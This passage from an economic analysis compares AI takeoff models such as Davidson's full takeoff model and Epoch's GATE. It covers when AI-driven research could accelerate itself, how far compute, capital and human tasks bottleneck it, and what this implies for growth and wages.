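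That conclusion depends on the default maximum, and Epoch's range goes up to $10^8$ times the starting level. With that maximum and AI doing all the research from the start, progress would speed up until software was about 370 times as efficient as it was initially, then slow down. The growth rate would peak only about 9% above its initial value. The FTM also limits software, so a λ/φ slightly above 1 isn't by itself a reason to expect an explosion in that model either.

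Letting chips improve makes a much bigger difference. Suppose spending on chips and the stock of ordinary capital stay constant, but AI also contributes to hardware research. Better hardware and better software both increase the number of digital workers, so the contributions of the two kinds of research add up. GATE's condition becomes

$$\kappa\left(\frac{\lambda_S}{\phi_S}+\frac{\lambda_H}{\phi_H}\right)>1.$$

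The left side is about 4.2 with the ratios in Epoch's documentation, 1.25 and 5.2, and about 1.5 with the lower ratios in its parameter list. In the FTM, with 30% of hardware research left to capital, the equivalent figure is about 4.9. All three figures are above 1, so both structures allow AI progress to accelerate until physical limits slow it. The direct channel mostly matters for whether software can accelerate before people have time to design and install better chips.

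### When AI outweighs human investment

Research would speed up for a while even without automation, because investors would hire more people and buy more equipment. Davidson estimates that AI contributes more than this rising human investment once it has automated about 25% of the tasks in hardware and software research. The threshold for spending on compute is about 45%.

The two figures differ because of the two channels within the FTM. AI works directly in research, but it raises spending on compute only by increasing world product, half of which Davidson assigns to capital. Investors were also going to increase chip spending faster than research budgets.

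Both estimates roughly agree with Davidson's other numbers. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI that performs a quarter of the cognitive tasks adds about 0.7 × 0.25 × 100%, or 17.5 percentage points, to the yearly growth of hardware research input. Davidson's figure for growth from human investment in hardware research is 17%. For chip spending, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 0.45 × 100%, or 22.5 points, compared with 22% growth from human investment in one of his illustrations.

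Since he expects AI to automate research tasks earlier than other work, the direct channel would pass its threshold well before the indirect one.

These thresholds come from the Cobb-Douglas version of the model, which has no bottlenecks, and they would be quite different in the CES version. With ρ at −0.5 and 100 digital workers per person, a 1% increase in AI labour at 25% automation raises the task composite by only 0.02% in the CES version, compared with 0.25% in the Cobb-Douglas version. AI could still contribute a lot at that stage, but mostly through automating more tasks and moving people to the rest.

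### How later work treats the two channels

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues include both channels in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They start with what they call the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and the more capable AI finds better algorithms. They add economic loops, in which AI raises output and the output pays for compute and data.

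They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers. In the core loop, this requires two elasticities to sum to more than 1. The first is the effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on further improvements, which is 1 − φ in the research law above. The second is its effect through AI's contribution to research, which is λ if AI does all the work. The sum 1 − φ + λ is greater than 1 exactly when λ/φ is, so this is the same condition as for direct research in the table.

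Their treatment of economic loops provides a check on the other bars. They use a rule from Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), which collects in a matrix the effect of each accumulating quantity on the growth of every other. Progress accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly the loops amplify each other, is greater than 1. For software and capital in GATE at full automation, ignoring depreciation, the matrix is

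$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1-\phi+\kappa\lambda & \alpha\lambda\\ \kappa & \alpha\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row shows how software improvements respond to software and to capital, and the second row shows the same for investment in new capital. The largest eigenvalue exceeds 1 exactly when λ/φ > (1 − α)/(1 − α − μ), which is the same threshold as when capital grows at the same rate as output.

In one of their economic loops, better AI raises output, which buys more training compute, which makes AI better, without any algorithmic research. They also point out that "output" could mean the revenue of a single AI company instead of world product, which makes the indirect channel look much faster than it does in GATE. World product grows by a few percent a year, while Cunningham and colleagues report that an AI company's revenue has typically tripled in a year. And most of the money that AI companies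 spend comes from investors, who can respond to better AI before it has earned anything. GATE's planner can imitate this by giving research a larger share of output, but the model has no AI companies whose revenue or funding could change.

Current evidence favours a direct channel from AI to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They also cite Yotzov and colleagues' 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI has started doing research work, at least at one leading company, before making much difference to most of the economy, which is the order Davidson assumed in 2023. OpenAI's figure doesn't measure how much its research gained,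 though, because using more compute for coding doesn't necessarily speed up discovery.

Cunningham and colleagues attempt a rough calibration of the core loop alone, partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Based on past trends, they assume algorithmic efficiency grows about as fast as research effort, which gives a return to research of 1. They also estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by *e* (about 2.7) raises the index by about 6.5 points. Each point must then increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

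Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was little sign that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported about a fourfold increase in their productivity, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

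So the loop seems to have a bit over half the strength it needs. Replacing their return to research with Davidson's 1.25 would lower the requirement to about 12% a point, which is still more than 9%. The fourfold figure is also very likely too high, since staff estimated it themselves and it concerns human tasks, which are only one part of research. On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect per point is rising. In a note on the website of METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, two of them describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

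*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models direct feedback. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections, which is greater than 1 if feedback outweighs the rising difficulty of further progress. In the model's simplest version, higher baseline research productivity speeds up progress but doesn't affect whether the process amplifies itself. The same is true in the derivation above, where θ changes the speed of research but doesn't appear in any of the bars. Rapid progress today is therefore weak evidence that feedback is strong enough to make the process amplify itself.

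Cunningham and colleagues also separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Davidson's two levels of automation make a similar distinction, but in his model a single training run raises both. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, algorithms could improve faster and faster while broad capabilities lagged behind, perhaps because useful data on messier work is scarce. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. GATE can't produce a narrow acceleration because it has only one variable for the share of tasks automated.

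They divide software research further than either takeoff model does. Suppose AI training requires two processes, its total compute is the sum of what each uses, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress speeds up at first, but as the improved process comes to need little compute, the other accounts for nearly all of the total and the acceleration stalls. Some processes also have little room to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, better code can at most double its speed. The FTM and GATE both use a single measure of software efficiency, which doesn't capture these temporary spurts.

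Unlike Davidson's model, theirs has no research sector that designs better chips, though output can buy more compute. They list research on hardware and data among the extensions they would like to make. Hardware research could be the most important of those extensions for long-run forecasts, given how much it adds to the combined condition in both takeoff models. It matters less for their immediate question of whether AI could accelerate its own progress using the chips that companies already have or can buy.

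## How far unautomated inputs limit production

AI labour can speed up production and research only as far as other inputs allow. In both takeoff models, these inputs include physical capital and people, who still do the tasks AI cannot do. AI research also needs chips for experiments. An input limits output less when abundant AI labour can substitute for it more easily, but economists have mostly measured substitution over small changes in inputs.

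### Tasks still done by people

The ceiling that human tasks place on the composite depends on ρ and the automated share, so better AI moves output towards the ceiling without raising it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025), not to be confused with Tonetti's co-author Charles Jones, calculates how quickly these gains diminish for a laboratory with a fixed budget. If machines become 1% more productive at the tasks they already do, the rate of progress rises by 1% times the machines' share of research spending.

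Because of the Baumol effect, the machines' share of research spending shrinks as they improve. Suppose half of all research tasks are automated, ρ is −0.5, and machines cost the same as people for the same work. Machines then receive 50% of spending, and a 10% improvement in them speeds up research by about 5%. Once machines cost a thousandth as much for the same work, their share is 9%, and a 10% improvement speeds up research by less than 1%.

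Automating more tasks raises the ceiling on production. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates how fast this is happening in AI research, using METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. If AI can do all research tasks up to a certain length, only the work in longer tasks is left for humans. From the 96 tasks in METR's collection, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

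Excluding the part of this progress that came from larger training runs, Tadepalli finds that each doubling of cumulative research input cuts the human share of tasks by a factor of about 2.5. The same doubling raises the ceiling on research about 11-fold, and a twofold rise would be enough to keep progress from slowing. Human tasks therefore look like a weaker constraint than the efficiency of running AI. When Tadepalli varies all the uncertain inputs, human tasks are the only obstacle to a self-sustaining acceleration in 7% of cases, and efficiency is the only obstacle in 37%.

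Tadepalli takes the elasticity of substitution from GATE and varies it from 0 to 0.83, but it accounts for only about 2% of the uncertainty over whether progress accelerates. For progress to accelerate, the return must exceed 1. At Tadepalli's central values it is 3.45, and it would still be 1.35 if tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, because people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

But if long tasks make up more of research, σ matters a lot. At the low end of Tadepalli's range for how quickly the amount of work falls with task length, the return is about 1.4 with GATE's σ and 0.5 with fixed proportions. METR's tasks are also a narrow sample. If some research tasks need judgement that AI lacks, however short the tasks are, the human share could stop shrinking and the ceiling would stay where it was.

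### Physical capital

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* limits the rise in GDP from unlimited cognitive labour to about fourfold while capital and technology stay the same. With a capital share of 0.5, a ρ of −0.5 and the task composite *T* measured relative to its starting value,

$$\frac{Y}{Y_0}=\left(0.5+0.5\,T^{-0.5}\right)^{-2}\;\longrightarrow\;0.5^{-2}=4.$$

GATE's Cobb-Douglas link has no such limit. The table compares it, at the earlier exponents of 0.6 and 0.65, with the fourfold limit and with the sixfold limit from Davidson's later summary.

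| Rise in task composite, capital fixed | Output, fourfold limit (ρ = −0.5) | Output, sixfold limit (ρ ≈ −0.39) | Output, GATE with exponent 0.6 | Output, GATE with exponent 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 100-fold | 3.3 | 4.0 | 16 | 20 |
| 1,000-fold | 3.8 | 5.0 | 63 | 89 |
| Without limit | 4 | 6 | no limit | no limit |

The choice of function changes output by less than a factor of two when the composite rises tenfold, but when the composite rises a thousandfold, GATE's output is more than ten times Davidson's.

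The fourfold limit applies to output per unit of capital, so the limit on total output rises as the economy builds more capital. To match GATE's 63-fold rise, an economy with the fourfold limit would need about 21 times as much capital. There would be good reason to build it, since the return on an extra unit would be about seven times its starting value.

Building it would take time, though. In the earlier example with GATE's figures, capital would need between five and six years to double even after output had quadrupled. The limit therefore allows fast growth but rules out an immediate jump. (In the FTM, the new capital would have to include robots as well as factories.)

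#### Uploaded researchers

Davidson makes goods production more constrained than research because of a thought experiment. Suppose someone could copy the smartest human minds into software and run billions of these "uploads" at 100 times human speed. He thinks they could speed up research a lot, but could not raise GDP nearly as much by providing goods and services with technology held fixed. They could manage existing farms and power stations better, but could not get unlimited food or electricity out of them.

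The thought experiment supports the ranking of the ceilings better than their particular values. Part of the difference between the ceilings for goods and hardware research comes from capital's smaller share of hardware research. With that share at 0.3 and the same ρ that gives the sixfold limit for goods, the ceiling on hardware research would be about 22. Davidson's ceiling of 100 also requires capital and thinking to substitute for each other more easily in research than in goods production, which he bases on his sense of what the uploads could achieve.

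Holding technology fixed also matters. In practice the uploads would design better farms and power stations, although someone would still have to build them.

#### Short-run and long-run substitution

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour suggest a tight limit. Jones and Tonetti cite surveys with typical elasticities around 0.5, Oberfield and Raval's estimates of 0.5 to 0.7, and Young's of about 0.4 to 0.5. If capital's share is one half, these elasticities imply that unlimited labour alone could raise output to between 1.6 and 5 times its initial level. Davidson's sixfold limit is slightly above that range.

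Longer-run studies tend to find that inputs substitute for each other more easily. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, mentions an explanation from Charles Jones (2003). When labour suddenly becomes abundant, firms lack the equipment to use it well. Over time they invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs, and the economy behaves more like a Cobb-Douglas function.

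On this view, the FTM's limit is a better guide to the first years after AI labour becomes abundant, and GATE's function to later decades. GATE uses the same function throughout, so it probably overstates how much output rises before new capital and new methods arrive.

Past experience may also not be enough to predict the long run. Most automation so far has replaced people with increasingly cheap machines. Abundant AI labour would instead require production methods that use more thinking and less equipment. Better planning can reduce waste and keep machines running for more hours, but there is much less historical evidence on the limits of such methods.

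### Compute for experiments

Experiments already use a large part of AI companies' compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while final training runs used 10%. If AI greatly increased the number of researchers while the stock of chips stayed the same, most of the researchers could be left waiting for experiments.

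Davidson's Forethought note expresses this with a CES function in which cognitive labour and compute have equal weights and output is the speed of software progress. At a ρ of −0.2, unlimited researchers could make progress at most $0.5^{-5}=32$ times as fast with today's chips. The weights matter as well:

| ρ | Speed limit, compute's weight 0.3 | Speed limit, equal weights | Speed limit, compute's weight two-thirds |
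|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 11 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −0.4 | 20 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 410 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 170,000 | 1,024 | 58 |

If a laboratory spends its money efficiently, each weight equals that input's share of initial spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of research spending in US data. That would leave 0.3 for physical inputs. The paper uses a Cobb-Douglas function, so research effort has no upper limit, and a thousandfold increase in cognitive labour raises it about 126-fold.

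Labour's share in AI looks lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for the rest, a ρ of −0.2 would limit the speed-up to 7.6-fold. Uncertainty about the weights can therefore affect the estimated limit as much as uncertainty about ρ.

Epoch AI has argued that these bottlenecks would soon stop an acceleration driven by software alone. It said there was no good estimate of ρ for AI research, and used a σ of 0.7 from US manufacturing as an example. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and, with equal weights, a limit of about six. Because ideas get harder to find, progress would slow once it neared the limit.

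#### Why Davidson expects a weaker limit

Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. The estimates are hard to make reliably and usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. They also measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, even unlimited labour could not produce a sixfold speedup, so either the answer or the usual CES assumptions must be wrong, and eight guesses are too few to tell which.

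Davidson also thinks that fast AI researchers could reorganise research in days or weeks, so the higher, long-run value of ρ might apply almost immediately. This may be too optimistic, because a laboratory would need experiments to find out which new research methods worked. He adds that AI researchers could in principle replace experiments by doing the calculations in their heads, but admits that this isn't practical. AI researchers run on chips too, so the calculations would almost certainly take more compute than the experiments.

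A stronger argument is that research needs experiments, and compute matters only because it limits how many a laboratory can run. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given capability, so software progress would increase both inputs to research. The FTM is stricter because it counts physical operations rather than experiments.

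The usual reply is that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs, and better algorithms do not increase the number of experiments that large. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn enough from much smaller experiments. He adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

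Neither answer is conclusive. The number of researchers grew over the same period, which could have hidden the effect of having fewer large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who find that efficiency in the initial stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many improvements work only in large models, small experiments may miss them. But developers may have found mostly large-scale improvements because they were building larger models, and they might look for different ones if their stock of chips were fixed.

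Davidson's most direct argument is that the limits implied by most economic estimates are too low to believe. After talking to AI researchers, he considers a maximum speed-up below 10x implausible and one below 30x somewhat implausible. Abundant researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the training process. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low limit. Nobody has seen a laboratory with thousands of times as many researchers per chip, so this argument, like the one about uploads, rests on intuition.

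He adds that AI could improve in several ways, such as through better training data or software that helps the model plan and use tools. A shortage of compute would stop progress only if it limited all of them. That makes an early stop less likely, but each of the methods that need less compute could also stop producing gains.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He expects values of ρ within his range to give similar results until cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold. With equal weights, a tenfold increase in labour multiplies output by 2.8 if ρ is −0.2 and by 3.2 if ρ is 0. But a thousandfold increase multiplies output by 10 and 32 respectively, so the bottleneck could matter sooner than he suggests.

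### Evidence on ρ

#### Spending at AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They inferred σ from how much more compute per researcher the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

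Using raw compute, they estimate a σ of 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6. At that value, abundant researchers could make up for scarce compute without limit. When they replace raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, they estimate a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more researchers would be useless without more large experiments.

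The two results come from different interpretations of the same trends. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages while companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if compute could easily replace researchers. But models grew so fast that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages. If that is the relevant price, the growing share suggests that companies could not do without large experiments.

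The data do not show which interpretation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct series for research compute, so they assumed that it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, so the estimate near zero reflects how staff numbers moved with prices and training compute, not how the number of experiments actually changed. They warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time.

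The 90% figure for OpenAI's experiments also implies a much higher ratio of about nine to one, although the two sources may define research and training differently. An error would bias the estimates only if it changed. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and the estimates give little reason to prefer either side of the dispute about Davidson's range.

#### Growth accounting

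Jones and Tonetti study the US economy from 1950 to 2023 and find that private business would have had almost no productivity growth if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. They project that automation will speed up growth, but that output will be only 4% higher by 2040 than it would be without the acceleration.

These results assume a σ of 0.5 (a ρ of −1), so they are not evidence for that value. The automation figures come from asking ChatGPT what fraction of tasks machines did at various dates, which Jones and Tonetti call the weakest part of their preliminary paper. The growth data don't determine σ either, because when capital and labour receive stable shares of income, the productivity growth attributed to each does not depend on σ.

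Jones and Tonetti argue for a low σ from the studies of capital and labour. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them in the tasks machines already do and also switch some tasks from people to machines. Estimates that capture both responses should be higher than the elasticity between tasks alone. Jones and Tonetti conclude that the task elasticity is probably 0.5 or lower. That would put ρ at −1 or below, a tighter limit on substitution between tasks than the FTM or GATE assumes.

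Their other sign that σ is below 1 is the fall in computers' share of income, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. But σ could be only slightly below 1. Suppose computing became a thousand times cheaper relative to other goods after 2000. If computers did the same tasks throughout, the observed fall would imply a σ of about 0.95. A σ of 0.5 would have made the share fall about 32-fold, but computers clearly took over many new tasks, which could have offset much of that fall. Without a good measure of those new tasks, the declining share is consistent with a wide range of values for σ.

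#### More code, but how much more research?

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. This would make sense if releases also need design, testing and decisions that AI has sped up less. But we can't infer ρ from these figures without knowing how much weight to put on coding. If the two figures described the same projects, they would fit either a Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of about 0.25 on coding or a ρ of about −2.3 with a weight of one half. The 180% is also an upper figure, and firms may take time to change the rest of their work.

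Anthropic's reports similarly don't show which tasks still depend on people. Cunningham and colleagues cite its figure that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also said in September 2026 that Claude, its AI model, led 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided this work into 378 categories and rated how far each was automated, but it published only aggregate shares.

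Suppose "leading" 26% of the work meant fully automating 26% of research tasks. Even unlimited AI labour could then make research at most 2.5 times as fast if ρ is −0.5, or 1.8 times as fast if ρ is −1. If Anthropic's research has not doubled in speed, strong bottlenecks are one explanation. Alternatively, people may still do much of the work Claude leads, or Claude may not yet be much more productive at it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require measuring the automated share, the amount of AI labour and the speed of research together.

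#### From small changes to thousandfold ones

Better data on ordinary changes would still leave a large gap, because different values of ρ predict almost the same response to a small increase. With equal weights and the other input fixed, the CES function gives

| ρ | Output when one input doubles | 10-fold increase | 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 |
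| −0.5 | 1.37 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

A study that doubled one input would have to tell a 41% gain in output from a 37% gain to separate the Cobb-Douglas case from Davidson's best guess for tasks. Even a perfect study of a doubling could not show that ρ stays constant as inputs grow a thousandfold. ρ could rise as firms reorganise, or fall if they use up the easy ways to economise on a scarce input. The published estimates justify taking bottlenecks seriously, but not setting a precise ceiling on output, such as four or 32 times its starting level.

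Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. As the table shows, the answers would need to be implausibly precise to identify ρ. They also propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, using AI in place of people to reduce the cost. This could be far more informative, because a company can give a team a hundred times as much AI labour far more easily than a hundred times as many people. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour alone would raise output tenfold at a ρ of 0, about sixfold at −0.2 and about 3.3-fold at −0.5, and these differences are large enough to measure.

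## Which forecasts depend on the production structure

The published results for the two models don't include a clean test of the production structure, which would mean running each model twice and changing only the nesting between runs. They do show the effects of changing some parameters and optional features, and simple calculations with the production functions can provide some of the missing evidence.

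### How long takeoff lasts

In the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the median time from 20% to 100% automation is 3.6 years, counting only simulations that reach full automation before 2100. The median date for full automation is 2045. Davidson's summary, based on 10,000 simulations, has slightly different medians of 2.9 years and 2043. Neither document explains the difference, but it is tiny beside the spread of results:

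| Years from 20% to 100% automation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Tasks in hardware and software research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Whole economy, with a lower training requirement | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own judgement, whole economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

The third row lowers the median training requirement from about $10^{36}$ to $10^{31}$ 2020-FLOP. For the last row, Davidson adjusted the results by eye to allow for sudden jumps in AI ability, which would shorten takeoff, and for delays in developing and deploying AI, which would lengthen it.

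The 2100 cut-off also lowers these figures. At least a tenth of the main simulations don't reach full automation by then, mostly those in which AI is hard to develop and takeoff is slow.

Davidson also breaks down his takeoff estimate of about three years. With a gap of four orders of magnitude and no help from AI in production or research, a rough calculation gives eight years. The FTM has more bottlenecks and gives 12. Letting AI do tasks in goods production and research cuts that to five. The simulations then exclude parameter combinations that imply AI had already automated more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. This lowers the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and shortens takeoff to about four years. Allowing that research may be easier to automate than other work removes another year.

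Under Davidson's best guesses, the task-based functions shorten takeoff by about seven years. But this is the effect of including automation in the model at all, and other ways of combining the tasks might have a similar effect.

#### What matters most

To rank the parameters, Davidson moved each one from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. These had the most effect on takeoff speed, in order:

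1. The training requirement for full automation
2. The effective FLOP gap
3. The penalty for duplicated research effort, λ
4. The returns to software research
5. How much easier research is to automate than other work
6. The substitution parameter between cognitive tasks in research
7. How far extra runtime compute can make up for less training

The list includes neither capital shares nor ρ for goods production. The ranking depends on the ranges Davidson chose, and the range for the training requirement is very wide. Changing one parameter at a time also misses interactions between parameters. For example, ρ should matter more when the gap is wide, because there is then a longer period when AI can do only some of the tasks.

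The training requirement comes first for two reasons. A low requirement leaves less room for a wide gap, because the gap has to fit between today's training runs and full automation. A low requirement also means that when takeoff begins, companies are still using a small share of the world's chips for their largest run. Davidson assumes this share can triple every year until it reaches a cap, so companies could cross a gap of two orders of magnitude in two or three years without any help from AI.

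Research parameters can still change the forecast dates a lot. In the online version of Davidson's model, with his best-guess inputs, lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by about five years, from 2040 to 2045.

Davidson's summary doesn't give a takeoff time for the Cobb-Douglas version. For a given amount of AI labour, partial automation is less useful in the CES version, which is a reason to expect a slower takeoff. Estimating how much slower would require a run that changes only the production function.

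### GATE's growth path

With GATE's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. According to Epoch AI, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30%, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI has automated 50% to 70%.

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) put the chance of reaching the 2027 growth figure at about one in a thousand. Growth that fast would require the average sector, including sectors such as housing and manual mining, to expand by about a quarter in a year. Epoch itself calls the figure extremely unlikely.

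The forecast depends heavily on investment. The planner puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, while Epoch AI's starting figure for actual spending on compute is $200 billion. So much investment is necessary because of the compute that automation requires under Epoch's default settings. Full automation takes $10^{36.5}$ eFLOP, and AI begins to automate further tasks at about $10^{30.6}$. Extra runtime compute can make up for 2.5 orders of magnitude of training, so 30% automation takes a training run of roughly $10^{29.4}$, about 5,000 times the largest run at the start of the simulation and 24 times the compute available that year for running AI.

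Epoch has published a few variations:

| Change from the default | Result |
|---|---|
| Lower ρ | Growth usually still accelerates sharply in the first five years |
| Research wedge of 10 | Initial AI investment barely changes |
| Research wedge and doubtful investors | Initial AI investment falls from 24% to about 15% of output |
| Both of these, and no movement of labour | 12% growth at 40% automation, explosive growth around full automation |

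The doubtful investors start out believing there is a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks. The last run changes three things at once, so it doesn't show how much labour mobility matters. Epoch gives no growth figures for a positive μ in this set of results, so the effect of a fixed factor such as land is also unclear.

Epoch AI warns that some of GATE's results may be optimisation errors, and advises users who get a strange result to change the parameters slightly and see whether it changes a lot. This check detects unstable results, but not cases where the solver reaches the same poor plan every time. Golub found the online curves too jagged and suggested smoothing them, which would make the charts easier to read but could hide evidence of these errors.

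### Conclusions that barely depend on the nesting

The early growth effect of automation depends little on how the model joins tasks to capital. Suppose the automated share rises from 10% to 30%, AI labour is plentiful, and capital is fixed. At GATE's default ρ, the task composite rises by a factor of 1.89. The Cobb-Douglas link turns that into a 51% rise in output. If the link were a CES function with the ρ of −0.39 inferred from Davidson's sixfold limit, and the same initial capital share, output would rise by 49%. Spread over two years, that is 23% growth a year in the first case and 22% in the second. (The match with GATE's forecast for 2027 is a coincidence, because capital and automation follow different paths in the simulation.)

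The prediction that growth accelerates greatly near full automation is also fairly robust, because human tasks then stop holding back output whatever the value of ρ. But it relies on assumptions both models share, especially that AI can eventually do all the relevant work and that businesses adopt it without long delays.

In both models, a wider gap between early and full automation makes the transition longer if other parameters, including the training requirement, stay the same. This follows from measuring progress by the size of the largest training run.

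### Conclusions whose size depends on it

How fast output grows during partial automation depends on ρ and the speed of automation. The growth rates below come from the same calculation, with automation rising from 10% to 30% of tasks, GATE's Cobb-Douglas link and fixed capital. They are upper limits for this source of growth because the calculation assumes unlimited AI labour.

| ρ and labour mobility | Growth a year, if it takes two years | Growth a year, if it takes ten years |
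|---|---|---|
| −0.2, free movement | 63% | 10% |
| −0.65, free movement | 23% | 4.2% |
| −0.65, no movement | 13% | 2.5% |
| −5, free movement | 10% | 2.0% |

This helps explain why lowering ρ didn't remove the acceleration in Epoch's runs. Even at the lowest value GATE allows, growth can reach 10% a year if automation is fast enough. But spreading the same automation over ten years greatly reduces growth at any of these values. Disagreements about training requirements and investment can therefore affect growth forecasts as much as disagreements about substitution.

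The size of the gap between AI progress and its economic effects also depends on the structure. Davidson gives median doubling times for several quantities in the years before full automation:

| Years before full automation | Computation per dollar | Software efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
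| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Five years before full automation, software doubles more than three times as fast as output. Davidson thinks the real difference would be larger, because the model leaves out delays in deploying AI and so makes output grow too quickly. A tighter limit from scarce capital would also widen the difference, but no published run shows by how much.

### Conclusions that can reverse

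#### Wages before full automation

Neither model's headline results include wages, and *GATE* lists the lack of wages, prices and interest rates as a limitation. The production functions do imply a wage if people earn what an extra worker adds to output. Take ρ at −0.5 between tasks, unlimited AI labour on the automated ones, free movement of people and fixed capital. The wage relative to its starting level is then

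| Tasks automated | Cobb-Douglas link, GATE's exponent of 0.65 | CES link with Davidson's sixfold limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 89 | 0.63 |

Because of the Baumol effect, nearly all of the task composite's income goes to the people doing the remaining tasks. GATE fixes the composite's share of output, so wages rise as fast as output. With the CES link, by contrast, capital becomes the scarce input. At 90% automation, output has risen fivefold, but the composite's share has fallen from 50% to about 6%, so wages drop by more than a third.

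The calculation shows only that the link between tasks and capital can determine whether wages rise or fall, at least while capital is slow to adjust. People who can't change tasks could lose in either case, since they would have to match AI's cost to compete with it. The calculation isn't a forecast of wages in the FTM, where capital grows and enough new capital would reverse the fall in wages.

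#### Fast AI progress in a normal economy

Davidson expects AI to go from being able to do all cognitive work to being far better than people at nearly all of it in less than a year. By then, he argues, companies could run enough AI researchers to increase the labour in software research more than tenfold, and the next doubling of software efficiency might take a month or less. His estimate allows for delays from costly experiments and long training runs.

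According to Epoch AI, software in GATE could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000%. This is partly because, at the default λ, making software 100 times as efficient within a year would take a research budget more than 30 times today's world output, even if ideas did not become harder to find. Someone who uses GATE to argue that AI can't advance much faster than the economy is therefore relying on the model's assumption that research is bought with output, and on its low estimate of how much that spending improves software.

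#### Whether a slower takeoff comes sooner

Davidson concludes that a slower takeoff brings full automation forward if the training requirement for full automation stays the same. When the gap between that requirement and the one for the early tasks is wider, smaller training runs are enough to automate the early tasks, so AI starts to help with research earlier.

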